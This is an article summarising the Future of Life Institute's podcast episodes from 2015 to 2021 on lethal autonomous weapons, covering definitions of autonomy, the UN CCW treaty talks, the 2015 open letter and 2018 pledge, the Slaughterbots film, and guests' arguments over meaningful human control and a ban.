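# The Future of Life Institute's podcast episodes on lethal autonomous weapons, 2015–2021

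## The campaign, the treaty talks and the first interviews, 2015–2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that FLI began mainly as an academic group, which funded AI safety research grants in 2015 and brought researchers together. In 2015 it also joined a campaign for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which search for, select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. From 2016 its podcast carried interviews about these weapons with researchers, lawyers, campaigners and a former Pentagon official.

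### What makes a weapon autonomous

People who argue about autonomous weapons often have different machines in mind. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group that drafted American policy on autonomy in weapons, had watched diplomats at the United Nations talk past each other because some pictured the Terminator and others "a Roomba with a gun on it". In FLI's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), Scharre defined an autonomous weapon by its functions rather than its intelligence. Such a weapon searches for targets, identifies them, decides whether to attack, and then starts and completes the attack by itself.

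Many existing weapons fall outside that definition. In the Second World War, German submarines fired torpedoes that used microphones to steer towards the sound of a ship's propellers. Scharre calls such homing munitions semi-autonomous, because the crew already knows that a ship is there and chooses to attack it. An autonomous weapon searches a wide area where its users only suspect there is an enemy. Scharre could name few of those: the Israeli Harpy, a drone that hunts for radar signals, and a couple of American experiments from the 1980s and 1990s. Some speakers would not call the Harpy a "lethal autonomous weapon", because it attacks radars and they reserve the term for weapons aimed at people.

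In FLI's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre explained autonomy as the freedom to perform some task, in some environment, for some period of time. A thermostat has a little autonomy, and so do many weapons. The degree is usually described by whether a human is in, on or out of "the loop". A person is in the loop when the machine waits for their approval, as a computer does when it asks before making a backup. A person at home with a thermostat is on the loop, because it switches the heating by itself but they can change the setting. When everyone has gone out, humans are out of the loop, because nobody can intervene until they come home.

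Scharre thinks that what matters with weapons, as with a thermostat, is how long they run before a person can step in. A thermostat works the same way after its owner leaves the house, but it runs for longer before anyone can adjust it. By his count, at least 30 countries have defences for ships, bases and vehicles that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically while a crew supervises. But supervision can be of little use. Scharre pointed to fatal crashes of cars on autopilot, in which the drivers were free to take over at any moment but in practice had no time to.

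### How the treaty talks work

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans lasers designed to blind people. The discussions began as informal meetings of experts and moved in 2017 to a Group of Governmental Experts, a body open to all the treaty's member states.

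The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision that all the others support. The rule applies long before there is a text to vote on. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) explained that states needed consensus that November just to continue the talks. A government that dislikes the idea of a ban can refuse another round of talks, refuse to let the talks become negotiations, or refuse the final wording. It can also agree to each step but slow the process down. However, the rule also gives the states most likely to build the weapons a reason to keep taking part.

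### The open letter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for the letter that made FLI known in this field, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell had addressed the CCW's meeting in April 2015. On 28 July he and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented the letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. FLI helped organise the letter and hosted the signatures. Walsh told *Communications of the ACM* (2015) that the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

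FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) covers weapons such as armed quadcopters that find and kill people who fit a set description. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The letter calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control requires a person to understand an attack, not merely press a button. The word "offensive" presumably exempts the missile defences that navies already use.

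The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and that if any major military power pushed ahead with them, the others would follow, making an arms race "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, these weapons would not need costly, hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power would be able to mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would then reach the black market, and later terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would find them ideal for assassination or for killing members of one ethnic group. The signatories therefore wanted to stop the race before it started. They anticipated the objection that using machines spares soldiers' lives, and answered that a war is easier to begin when the attacker loses fewer lives. They also had a professional worry that AI weapons would turn the public against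 AI in general.

Campaigners thought autonomous weapons were further away than engineers did. Russell (2022) recalled that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners spoke of 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Russell himself thought that all the components existed by 2015 and that putting them together would not be difficult.

If anyone can make the weapon cheaply from ordinary parts, the danger is greater, but a ban is also harder to police, because inspectors have no scarce material to look for as they do with a nuclear programme. The letter contains no answer to this problem, and Russell didn't offer one until two years later.

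FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed the letter within a day or so. By mid-January 2016, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers and over 17,000 others. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In 2018, FLI followed the letter with a pledge to take no part in making autonomous weapons.

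### The podcast

The podcast has no episodes from 2015, so there is no interview from the summer the letter came out. Its first episode on autonomous weapons, *Heather Roff and Peter Asaro on Autonomous Weapons*, was released on 30 November 2016. FLI's undated episode list has only six older episodes, so if they appeared about once a month, the show began in mid-2016.

Ariel Conn hosted the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) main podcast for its first few years. In April 2018 her colleague Lucas Perry began a separate series, the AI Alignment Podcast, about how to make AI systems do what people want. Its first episode was *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (FLI, 2018). The two shows ran side by side, but FLI now files Perry's series, 29 episodes up to 2020, as part of the main podcast. On 1 November 2019, Revathi Kumar announced in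 *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that Conn was handing the main show to Perry as well. Perry's first episode of the main show is dated 31 October in FLI's archive, *Our content*.

Conn recorded one of her episodes on the weapons, *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons?*, at the CCW. Perry's last episode on them in this period was *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). The table also includes an episode on a related subject, automation and nuclear weapons.

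| Date | Host | Guests | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2016 | Ariel Conn | Heather Roff, Peter Asaro | Defining autonomy; who answers for mistakes |
| 7 July 2017 | Ariel Conn | Richard Moyes, Miriam Struyk | Banning nuclear and autonomous weapons |
| 31 July 2018 | Ariel Conn | Paul Scharre, Toby Walsh, Richard Moyes, Mary Wareham, Bonnie Docherty, Peter Asaro | The debate over a ban |
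| September 2018 | Ariel Conn | Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz | AI and nuclear weapons |
| April 2019 | Ariel Conn | Emilia Javorsky, Bonnie Docherty, Ray Acheson, Rasha Abdul Rahim | Arguments for a ban |
| 16 March 2020 | Lucas Perry (AI Alignment Podcast) | Paul Scharre | Human control, law and escalation |
| 25 February 2021 | Lucas Perry | Stuart Russell, Zachary Kallenborn | Drone swarms |

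### Roff and Asaro on autonomy and blame

Heather Roff, a research scientist at Arizona State University, was tired of hearing about the same two or three weapons in every discussion. At the CCW's 2015 meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for better data on what armies already had. Roff therefore built a database from public information, which she described to Conn in FLI's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). It held about 250 systems, nearly all in service, from the main manufacturers in the five biggest arms-exporting countries: Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. By that description, it would leave out Israeli systems such as the Harpy.

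Roff coded each weapon on some 20 variables, such as whether it navigates by GPS or recognises targets automatically, and combined them into three indices. Self-mobility is how well a system moves by itself. Self-direction is how well it finds a place or a target once it has its orders. Self-determination is its ability to plan and to update its own goals. A weapon can score high on one index and low on another, so Roff holds that autonomy is not a yes-or-no property. Many of the systems were also decades old, and their makers had upgraded them part by part, so people who watch only for brand-new robots may miss the change.

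Roff also thought the talk of loops did harm, because it was unclear which loop people meant. It could be the short one between pulling a trigger and hitting something, or the whole process by which NATO commanders set goals, vet targets and pick a weapon, which always includes a human somewhere. British defence officials joke about this as the "empty hangar problem", meaning that nobody will ever open a hangar and find that the aircraft has gone to war on its own. Roff preferred to ask what task people hand over to the machine, how broad it is, and how much they know before they let the machine begin. The longer the gap between starting the machine and the use of force, the more can change on the ground.

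Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted to avoid defining autonomy. The laws of war already require humans to decide on each attack, so a state should have to show that humans control the targeting and firing in each one, however its machines work. Asaro thought this removed much of the confusion. It does, but some of the difficulty shifts to defining "attack". Roff conceded that an attack need not mean every bullet and left states to settle how much more it could mean. A state that counts a week of patrolling as one attack could satisfy the rule without changing anything it does.

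In its notes to the episode, FLI describes the ethics of these weapons as "so much more complicated than other AI systems". The guests support this best when they compare the weapons with self-driving cars. If such cars run people over, victims sue the manufacturer, and the cars improve. But people hit by a bomb cannot sue the company that made it, so the company has little reason to make it safer unless its military customers insist. Criminal law does not solve this problem, because a conviction for a war crime generally depends on intent, and an autonomous weapon may hit the wrong people without anyone having intended it. Nor does it make sense to punish the machine. Asaro feared that commanders would come to find this lack of accountability convenient, and would explain an atrocity as something the robots just did that day.

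Under strict liability, whoever deploys the weapon would be legally responsible for everything it does. Both guests doubted that this would work. Asaro observed that in practice people are not held responsible for events they could not anticipate, and Roff added that the law of armed conflict has no doctrine of negligence. Asaro admitted that nobody would know how courts would treat such cases until some arose, so the accountability gap was still a prediction, though a well-reasoned one.

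Roff's other argument, which does not depend on courts, is about proportionality. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the likely harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. If she sends out a weapon that goes from one attack to the next without checking back, she has in effect left that judgement to the weapon. Roff considered this illegal, immoral and "frankly conceptually impossible too", since nobody can pass a moral duty to a thing that has no moral duties.

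Asaro recalled two accidents, one in which a Harpoon missile locked on to a merchant ship during an American test in the 1980s, and another in which an automatic gun killed bystanders during a test in South Africa. Roff was more worried about networked weapons and about commanders who overestimate what a system can do. Neither wanted to keep AI out of armed forces altogether.

### Moyes and Struyk on banning a weapon early

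The interview with Roff and Asaro came out weeks before the CCW decided to set up its Group of Governmental Experts. Miriam Struyk, programmes director of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, told Conn in FLI's *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk* (2017) that the group's first meeting had been cancelled for lack of money. Struyk counted 19 states in favour of a ban and more than 70 taking part in the discussions.

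Moyes runs Article 36, the British organisation that named the standard of meaningful human control. He and Struyk had both campaigned against nuclear weapons, and when they spoke, a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons was less than two weeks from completion. Moyes thought the treaty worth having even though the nuclear powers were not going to sign it, because it changed the legal background against which they defend their arsenals. He did not propose the same route for autonomous weapons, but the treaty was an example for anyone who had given up on reaching consensus.

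Campaigners for a pre-emptive ban, one that states agree before a weapon is in wide use, have no victims to point to. Moyes's precedent was the blinding laser, which states prohibited when they feared it would become a feature of the battlefield. The precedent is real, but it was an easier case because a laser built to blind people is one recognisable device, whereas Roff's database showed that autonomy is added to weapons one function at a time.

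Conn asked them about the claim that machines might choose targets better than soldiers do and so spare civilians. Struyk had heard similar promises about earlier weapons, which disappointed as soon as armies used them, and noticed that the promises came mostly from states likely to own the new weapons first. Struyk said those states should imagine the weapons being used against their own soldiers. Moyes distrusted the premise that people in a war can be sorted neatly into those who deserve violence and those who do not. He said that writing such labels into software would create a "micro bureaucracy of algorithms", and he thought violence should stay "messy to some extent" so that people would keep seeing it as a problem. Moyes was objecting to the whole manner of killing, which better accuracy would not change, but his argument would not persuade someone who believes that fewer civilians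 would die.

### Slaughterbots

By 2017 Russell had concluded that the researchers were not getting their message across. A very senior American defence official had assured him, in all seriousness, that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer in the Terminator films, although nobody in the campaign had said there was. Russell told Lucien Crowder (2017), of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he then wrote a one-page outline for a short film. A production company turned the outline into a script, keeping little of the original, and FLI paid for the film.

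*Slaughterbots* runs for just under eight minutes. It opens with a product launch, where the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and an explosive charge. The drone blows open a mannequin's skull. In the news reports that follow, unknown attackers use swarms of these drones to kill politicians at the US Capitol and then students at universities. At the end, Russell appears as himself and warns that there is still time to prevent this. The drones are entirely computer-generated. FLI released the film in November 2017, and campaigners showed it in Geneva that month at an event alongside the first meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts.

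Critics later disputed how realistic it was. Russell told Crowder that it needed no research breakthroughs. Within a few months, he said, he could get a quadcopter to find a particular person in a building and hand them a rose, and a wartime crash programme might mass-produce the armed version in under two years. His main point was that automation lets an attacker use far more drones. A few dozen drones need only a few dozen pilots, so there is little reason to automate them, but using tens of thousands is possible only if software chooses the targets. The number of people an attacker can kill then depends on how many drones the attacker can buy.

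This is also his answer to the problem that the open letter did not address. Recipes for chemical weapons are on the internet, he said, but the treaty against them still works because it keeps large quantities off the market and requires companies to find out who is placing big orders. A ban on autonomous weapons would not stop somebody from building five in a garage, but it could stop a factory from building a million, which is what he feared. The comparison works well for explosives and airframes but less well for software, which people can copy without ordering anything.

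The talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to continue them. Russell called that a small victory because any state could have blocked it, and he thought Russia was the most likely to do so in future. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, supported a ban. France and Germany sought a non-binding political declaration on human control but found little support. Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even. He thought a partial ban might be easier to get. It would cover weapons that target people but leave states free to automate submarine warfare and aerial combat.

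## The case for a ban and the doubts about it, 2018–2019

Max Tegmark announced the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) on 18 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm. The 2015 letter had asked governments to act, and the pledge again calls for international law against the weapons. Because none exists yet, its signatories also promise not to take part in or support the weapons' "development, manufacture, trade, or use". They argue that it is morally wrong to hand a machine the decision to kill a person. They also argue, on practical grounds, that the weapons would destabilise every country by making killing easier, safer for the attacker and harder to trace.

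Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported that more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge at its launch. By the time she recorded that month's podcast, more than 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed. The signatories included Google DeepMind, University College London, Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, Google's head of research and machine learning.

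According to Conn, the pledge covers only weapons that kill people with no human in the loop. Like the 2015 letter, it therefore leaves out remotely piloted drones and missile defences. A company could sign it and still sell armies target-finding software, as long as a person approved each strike.

The episode that accompanied the pledge, *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, lasts about two hours. Conn interviewed most of the guests separately, so they rarely respond to one another, although they disagree on many points. She told Paul Scharre that she personally supported a ban.

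### How much a commander can know

Richard Moyes wanted the phrase "meaningful human control" to shift the debate from machines to people. His organisation, Article 36 (2016), derives it from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that pressing a button without understanding the attack does not count as control, even though there is a human in the loop. Some human control is therefore required, and it must be substantive. States still have to define what makes it "meaningful".

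Article 36 suggests that the technology should be predictable, reliable and clear to its users. Under its proposal, the people who plan an attack need accurate information about their aim, the weapon and the place where it will operate. They must decide while that information is still accurate, and be able to stop a weapon that runs for a long time. People must also be accountable for the result, including those who supply the technology and the information.

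Scharre gave Conn an example of why time and place matter so much. A soldier sees an enemy tank and fires a missile, which uses radar to find the tank again because the tank will have moved. The soldier has in effect chosen the target if the missile can search only one kilometre for one minute, but a missile that can search 1,000 kilometres for eight hours is a completely different kind of weapon. Scharre compared the first to a police dog sent after a suspect and the second to a mad dog roaming the streets.

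If his distances are treated as square kilometres, and something the missile would mistake for a tank turns up once a day in each one (an invented rate), the first missile would have about a 1 in 1,440 chance of meeting such an object. The second would have more than 300 opportunities to make the same mistake, although its radar is just as good. The commander also knows less when she launches the second missile. With the first, she can check the one square kilometre just before firing, and little will change there in a minute. Over eight hours people come and go, and, as Article 36 points out, her own intentions may change after the launch.

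The US Navy once had a weapon towards the wide end of this range. In the 1980s its Tomahawk anti-ship missile could fly beyond the horizon to where a patrol aircraft had seen a Soviet ship, and then fly a search pattern, because the ship would have moved by the time the missile arrived. The Navy never used it. A retired officer told Scharre that people did not trust it to hit the right ship. It might also find nothing and waste an expensive missile. Scharre admitted he was partly guessing about why the Navy withdrew it, but he pointed out that a drone that can fly home removes the fear of waste.

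Scharre saw no obvious place to draw a line between one minute and eight hours. He had tried to write such rules at the Pentagon, and found that the right limit for tanks in a city would be wrong for ships on the high seas. Article 36 accepts this, and says that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area of land. But in places of equal complexity, more area and more time always mean less control.

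Moyes also had a legal reason for wanting limits. Heather Roff had left it to states to settle how much one "attack" could include, and he thought this could weaken the law. If states defined the word broadly enough, commanders would still approve every attack, but their approval would mean almost nothing. States' legal reviews of new weapons would not catch the problem, because the reviewers would be using the same broad definition.

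Nearly every government that had spoken on the subject accepted the need for some human control, but they disagreed about what it meant. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Conn that for some states good programming or a legal review was enough. Britain avoided the question by defining autonomous weapons as machines that understand a commander's intent, which Moyes considered science fiction. Roff, who had worked with him on the concept of human control, wrote years later in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that he had privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. She had not seen the term bring much clarity. She thinks human control means rules and procedures rather than a hand on the trigger, since nobody physically controls an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. She warned that people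 who insist on a hand on the trigger may prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon that would do less harm.

### Incompetent weapons and competent ones

Toby Walsh complained that people try to reduce the case against autonomous weapons to a single worry, when the worries change as the technology does. His worry for the next ten years or so was "stupid AI", meaning that armies would use algorithms that could not tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether harm to civilians was disproportionate. Once the machines became competent, he would fear their speed, endurance and accuracy. Engineers might build in ethical safeguards, but plenty of people would remove them.

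This distinction reconciles two seemingly contradictory arguments in the Future of Life Institute's list of reasons for a ban, published with the 2019 episode. The list includes both that the weapons will be error-prone and that they will be able to pick out people by ethnicity or place of worship. Both can be true, at different times or of different weapons. Better technology would therefore reduce the errors Walsh warns about but worsen the dangers he sees in more capable weapons.

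Walsh accepted some military uses of AI. He thought clearing minefields was a perfect job for a robot, and that software could help soldiers recognise civilians. But the algorithm that lets a self-driving car track and avoid pedestrians needs only a small change before a drone can use it to track and kill people. A ban therefore can't work by keeping the underlying technology away from armies.

### Reasons, dignity and blame

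Peter Asaro's main objection would apply however accurate the weapons became. He argued that killing is generally wrong and that exceptions, such as self-defence, require a justification, so whoever kills must have reasons. In his view, a computer that checks whether certain conditions hold and produces a result is following a rule, not having a reason. Writing the rules in advance does not help, because nobody then judges the particular case.

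From this Asaro drew an account of human dignity as a relation between people rather than an aura around each person. People respect one another's rights and must have sound reasons for overriding them. On this account, a person killed by a machine dies for no such reason, so the killing is arbitrary even if the person was a lawful target. He compared such killing to slavery and torture, which lower the value of human life for everyone in a society that accepts them.

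The obvious reply to Asaro is that an artillery shell has no reasons either, but the gunner does, and the commander who launches an autonomous weapon may too. I think this reply works for the missile that searches for one minute, where the commander has a reason to destroy that tank. It is much weaker for the missile that searches for eight hours, because she cannot have had a reason to kill somebody she did not know would be there. If so, Asaro's argument gives a moral basis for Moyes's limits on time and area, but does not show that every weapon that selects its own target is wrong.

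In 2016, Asaro had told Conn he worried that autonomous weapons would cause atrocities nobody intended. He now added that they could also make deliberate war crimes easier to commit and harder to punish. A commander could send a weapon to a village without knowing exactly what it would do, while suspecting and hoping that it would cause an atrocity, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove her intention.

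Asaro was also organising against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects of interest in the thousands of hours of video that American drones recorded. Google was working on it. Asaro granted that scanning video "doesn't seem too terrible". Humans still interpreted the pictures, chose the targets and fired. But automating the whole sequence would have to start with analysing the pictures, so he regarded Maven as the first step towards automatic targeting. He also thought the Pentagon was using the contract to reach engineers it could not hire because it could not match technology companies' salaries.

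More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and almost 1,200 academics signed another in their support. Google agreed not to renew the Maven contract but would keep working on it until the end of 2018. Dean could sign the pledge while Google was still working on Maven because the pledge did not cover systems that left the decision to kill to a human.

### Why some bans work

Scharre doubted both that autonomous weapons without human control over targeting would make war any better and that states would manage to ban them. He found it suspicious that so few people shared both doubts. Those who thought the weapons terrible tended to think a ban would be easy, and those who thought bans useless tended to think the weapons would be wonderful.

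For his book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre had listed every attempt he could find to control a weapon, going back to ancient Indian rules against poisoned and barbed arrows. Supporters and opponents of a ban could both find examples among the successes and failures, so he looked for what the successes had in common.

Scharre's first criterion for a workable ban was a clear rule. In the Second World War the European powers all held large stocks of mustard gas but did not use them on the battlefield against each other. They also tried at first not to bomb cities, but this did not last. By Scharre's account, a German bomber strayed off course at night and hit central London, Churchill had Berlin bombed in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Pilots could break a rule to bomb only military targets by getting lost in the dark, but nobody would break a ban on gas by accident. For the same reason,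 Scharre did not expect armies to keep a rule that allowed autonomous weapons only outside populated areas.

He next compared how horrible a weapon seems with how useful it is. Nuclear weapons are far worse than chemical weapons, but most countries have given up only the latter because they value nuclear weapons more. An agreement is also easier to reach if few countries have to join it. Whether it is legally binding matters less than people expect, since states have broken treaties in wartime and have sometimes kept to unwritten limits.

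He also worried about the campaign's method. Public pressure had worked against landmines and cluster munitions, which were maiming people every day, but autonomous weapons were still hypothetical and sounded to many people like science fiction. While he waited at CNN to discuss FLI's pledge, someone in the break room asked what he would be talking about, and he heard himself explain that some AI scientists had promised not to build killer robots. For most of history, he said, great powers had driven attempts to ban weapons, usually because they feared that a rival would gain an advantage. He did not think that telling those powers their future weapons would break humanitarian law was "a winning argument". He would have started by asking what role humans should play in decisions to kill, and decided the form of the agreement later.

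### The blinding-laser precedent

Like Moyes in 2017, Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, cited the precedent of blinding lasers, which the CCW's members banned in 1995, before any army had used them in war. She also appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty should not delay action where there is a significant risk of public harm. The principle is a fair answer to governments that want to wait and see, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the weapons could save civilians, because that person also sees a risk in banning them.

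The ban on blinding lasers does well on two of Scharre's conditions, clarity and usefulness. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) explained that armies gave up little because they could often achieve the same thing with lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Crootof combined her own study of past bans with one by Sean Watts (Scharre credits both, though FLI's transcript has "Sean Welsh") and got twelve factors that favour success. She found that only one, an active civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons are uniquely useful where humans cannot survive or react in time, there is no agreement on where the category begins, and an inspector would have trouble telling whether a weapon was operating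 autonomously.

Blinding lasers fail Scharre's condition about numbers, yet the ban on them held. *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum Human Rights Watch sent to CCW delegates in 2015, says the Red Cross expected the lasers to cost no more than an ordinary rifle and to spread widely. So a weapon that many countries could make may still be controllable if the line is clear and giving it up loses little. Autonomous weapons have the most trouble meeting those two conditions, which is a problem for Docherty's argument.

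The memorandum contains a better argument for her side. Experts who met in 1991 warned rich countries that they would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, which helped persuade those countries' armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had the lasers. Scharre says this kind of self-interest moves great powers, and here it worked alongside the humanitarian motive. Docherty told Conn that a treaty can have both motives. Walsh made a similar argument in South Korea, telling his hosts that autonomous weapons would be much easier for North Korea to obtain than nuclear weapons had been.

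Even a well-drafted treaty would not solve the problem of verifying compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports arms control for military AI but concedes that it may do little for security without credible verification.

### The talks in 2018

Wareham counted 26 states in favour of a ban, up from the 19 that Miriam Struyk had counted a year earlier. About 85 states had spoken on the subject, and by Wareham's count a majority wanted to negotiate new law. Israel, Russia and the United States said it was too early to decide where the talks should lead, and under the CCW's consensus rule any of them could block the others from agreeing on a way forward. No government said it wanted killer robots, though Israel and the United States wanted to discuss possible benefits. UNA-UK, a British campaign member, also listed France and the United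 Kingdom among the opponents. Wareham described their positions more gently, saying that France wanted a political declaration with no legal force and that Britain seemed content with things as they were.

In April 2018 China unexpectedly called for a ban on using the weapons, but not on developing or producing them. The campaign added China to its list with an asterisk, the first it had given. Wareham still thought the move important, because a permanent member of the UN Security Council was now saying that existing law was not enough. Walsh couldn't tell whether China was sincere or just being disruptive. Chinese researchers had told him privately that they sympathised, but that saying so in public could end their careers.

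Five meetings in four years had added up to about five weeks of talks. Wareham wanted states to agree by the end of 2018 to negotiate a treaty, and believed they could then finish it within a year or two. Otherwise, she feared, they would end up in 20 years with something like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, when a few countries already had the weapons. Moyes expected procedure to take up most of the August meeting.

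### Four more arguments, from Geneva

All four guests on Conn's 2019 episode from the CCW, *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons?*, wanted a ban, unlike the sceptical Scharre. Conn asked each of them which argument moved them most.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist, saw a contrast between how doctors and diplomats were discussing AI. The American Medical Association had adopted the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that software should assist a doctor's judgement, not replace it, while diplomats were discussing whether software should be allowed to kill people without anyone's judgement. She was most frightened by the prospect of a weapon of mass destruction that could choose its victims by their faces or by where they lived. As a doctor, she preferred prevention to treatment, and she said the world had to agree by the end of 2019 that these weapons were immoral, or the chance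 might be gone. In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed principles that fell well short of this, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force.

Ray Acheson, of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, argued that people would write their prejudices into the targeting software, deliberately or not. Acheson cited as a precedent American drone strikes, in which men of military age were often treated as militants, and called this a form of violence based on sex. Surveillance since 2001 had sometimes led to transgender people being mistaken for terrorists in disguise, and some autistic people feared that software would misread their faces. Human soldiers have prejudices too, so the argument also depends on the claim that software would apply the same mistake everywhere at once.

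Rasha Abdul Rahim, of Amnesty International's technology programme, thought the Geneva talks were missing half the problem, because the CCW deals only with armed conflict and police forces also buy military equipment. Outside war the law is stricter. Officers may kill only to prevent an imminent threat to life or serious injury, and they must first try talking, then lesser force. Abdul Rahim doubted that a machine could move through those stages. Companies were already selling remote-controlled robots and drones for use against crowds, and in 2018 Israeli forces used ordinary drones fitted with tear gas on protesters at the Gaza fence. People operated all of these, so they are evidence of a trend but not of autonomous policing. However the technology develops, a CCW ban limited to armed conflict would not bind the police.

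Members of the public had asked Conn why these weapons should be banned if they already break the law. Docherty answered that governments interpret general rules differently, and a specific treaty would settle the matter. A treaty could also forbid developing and producing the weapons, while the existing laws of war mostly concern their use. It would also stigmatize the weapons, which would affect even countries that don't join.

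One of those general rules is the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. Where no treaty applies, it protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Docherty believed that autonomous weapons violate both. But her own organisation acknowledges in a memorandum that some experts treat the clause only as a guide to interpreting other law. That reading supports her case for a new treaty more than her claim that the weapons are already illegal.

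Docherty was persuaded by the arguments in combination, because solving one problem would leave the others in place. A machine that obeyed the law perfectly would still offend against dignity, and there would still be nobody to hold responsible. She thought human control would deal with nearly all of the problems together. When Conn asked whether anyone had defined human control, Docherty said there was no strict legal definition, but mentioned enough information for the operator, predictable machines, and limits on how far in time and space a weapon could get from the person who launched it. Article 36 had given delegates much the same list in 2016. Docherty thought states could settle the details in negotiations, which they had not yet agreed to start.

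## Accidents, escalation and drone swarms, 2020–2021

In March 2020, Paul Scharre told interviewer Lucas Perry on the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast that hardly anyone was building autonomous weapons. But eleven months later, Stuart Russell told Perry that anyone with enough money could already buy them. Russell was speaking alongside Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms and terrorism, in the institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021). Scharre and Russell mostly agreed about what the technology could do but disagreed about how people would use it and respond to it.

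### Starting from the human decision

Scharre thought it was a mistake to base rules on what machines can and cannot do. The Geneva talks began in 2014, as deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, was taking off, so limits based on that year's technology would soon have been out of date. They might have banned something that would later spare civilians, or allowed something disastrous. Scharre's example was an early ban on poison gas that covered only gas fired in artillery shells. In the First World War, the Germans released gas from canisters on the ground, which the wording allowed.

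Scharre preferred to ask which decisions people would want humans to make in war if they had every technology imaginable, and why. The laws of war only partly settle that question. They govern the effects of an attack and do not require a person to pick every target, but only humans can be responsible for obeying them. Scharre left the rest of the question open. A rule based on human decisions should last longer than one based on a weapon's components. It is also vaguer, which is awkward for Scharre because he found in his own history of weapons bans that the successful ones drew a clear line.

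Scharre, who fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, wanted people who insist on human decisions to admit that making them can harm soldiers. Soldiers who kill may suffer post-traumatic stress for the rest of their lives, and some turn to drugs or kill themselves. A democracy chooses its wars as a country, but a very small part of the population carries this burden. Scharre did not conclude that machines should take it over. He also asked what kind of society would fight a war and have nobody sleep uneasily afterwards.

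Perry suggested that the suffering might do some good by making people tired of war. Scharre replied that he rarely heard this from anyone who had been in a war. He argued that if killing at a distance were the problem, hand-to-hand fighting would be the most humane kind of war, and he pointed to the massacres in Rwanda. He suspected that many objections to autonomous weapons were really objections to war. But he took seriously the objection that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not have to rely on people who might refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, as some security forces did when communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe.

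### Testing for a war nobody has fought

A company can test a self-driving car on the roads where it will operate. Waymo, according to Scharre, also simulated ten million miles of driving every day. Armies can build simulations too, but they do not know what the next war will look like. They also face enemies who try to trick the system, a problem that self-driving cars generally do not have. Software that does well in training may therefore fail badly in battle. If it fails to attack, that is mainly a problem for the army that bought it, but if it attacks the wrong target, it may kill civilians or set off a crisis.

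Scharre imagined an autonomous weapon shooting down another country's aircraft during a tense period. The government that launched the weapon would have to convince its rival that the shootdown was an accident. In January 2020 the United States had deliberately killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq. Scharre thought that national pride might also push a government to retaliate for an accident. He doubted that this alone would start a war, but thought it would make a crisis harder to calm.

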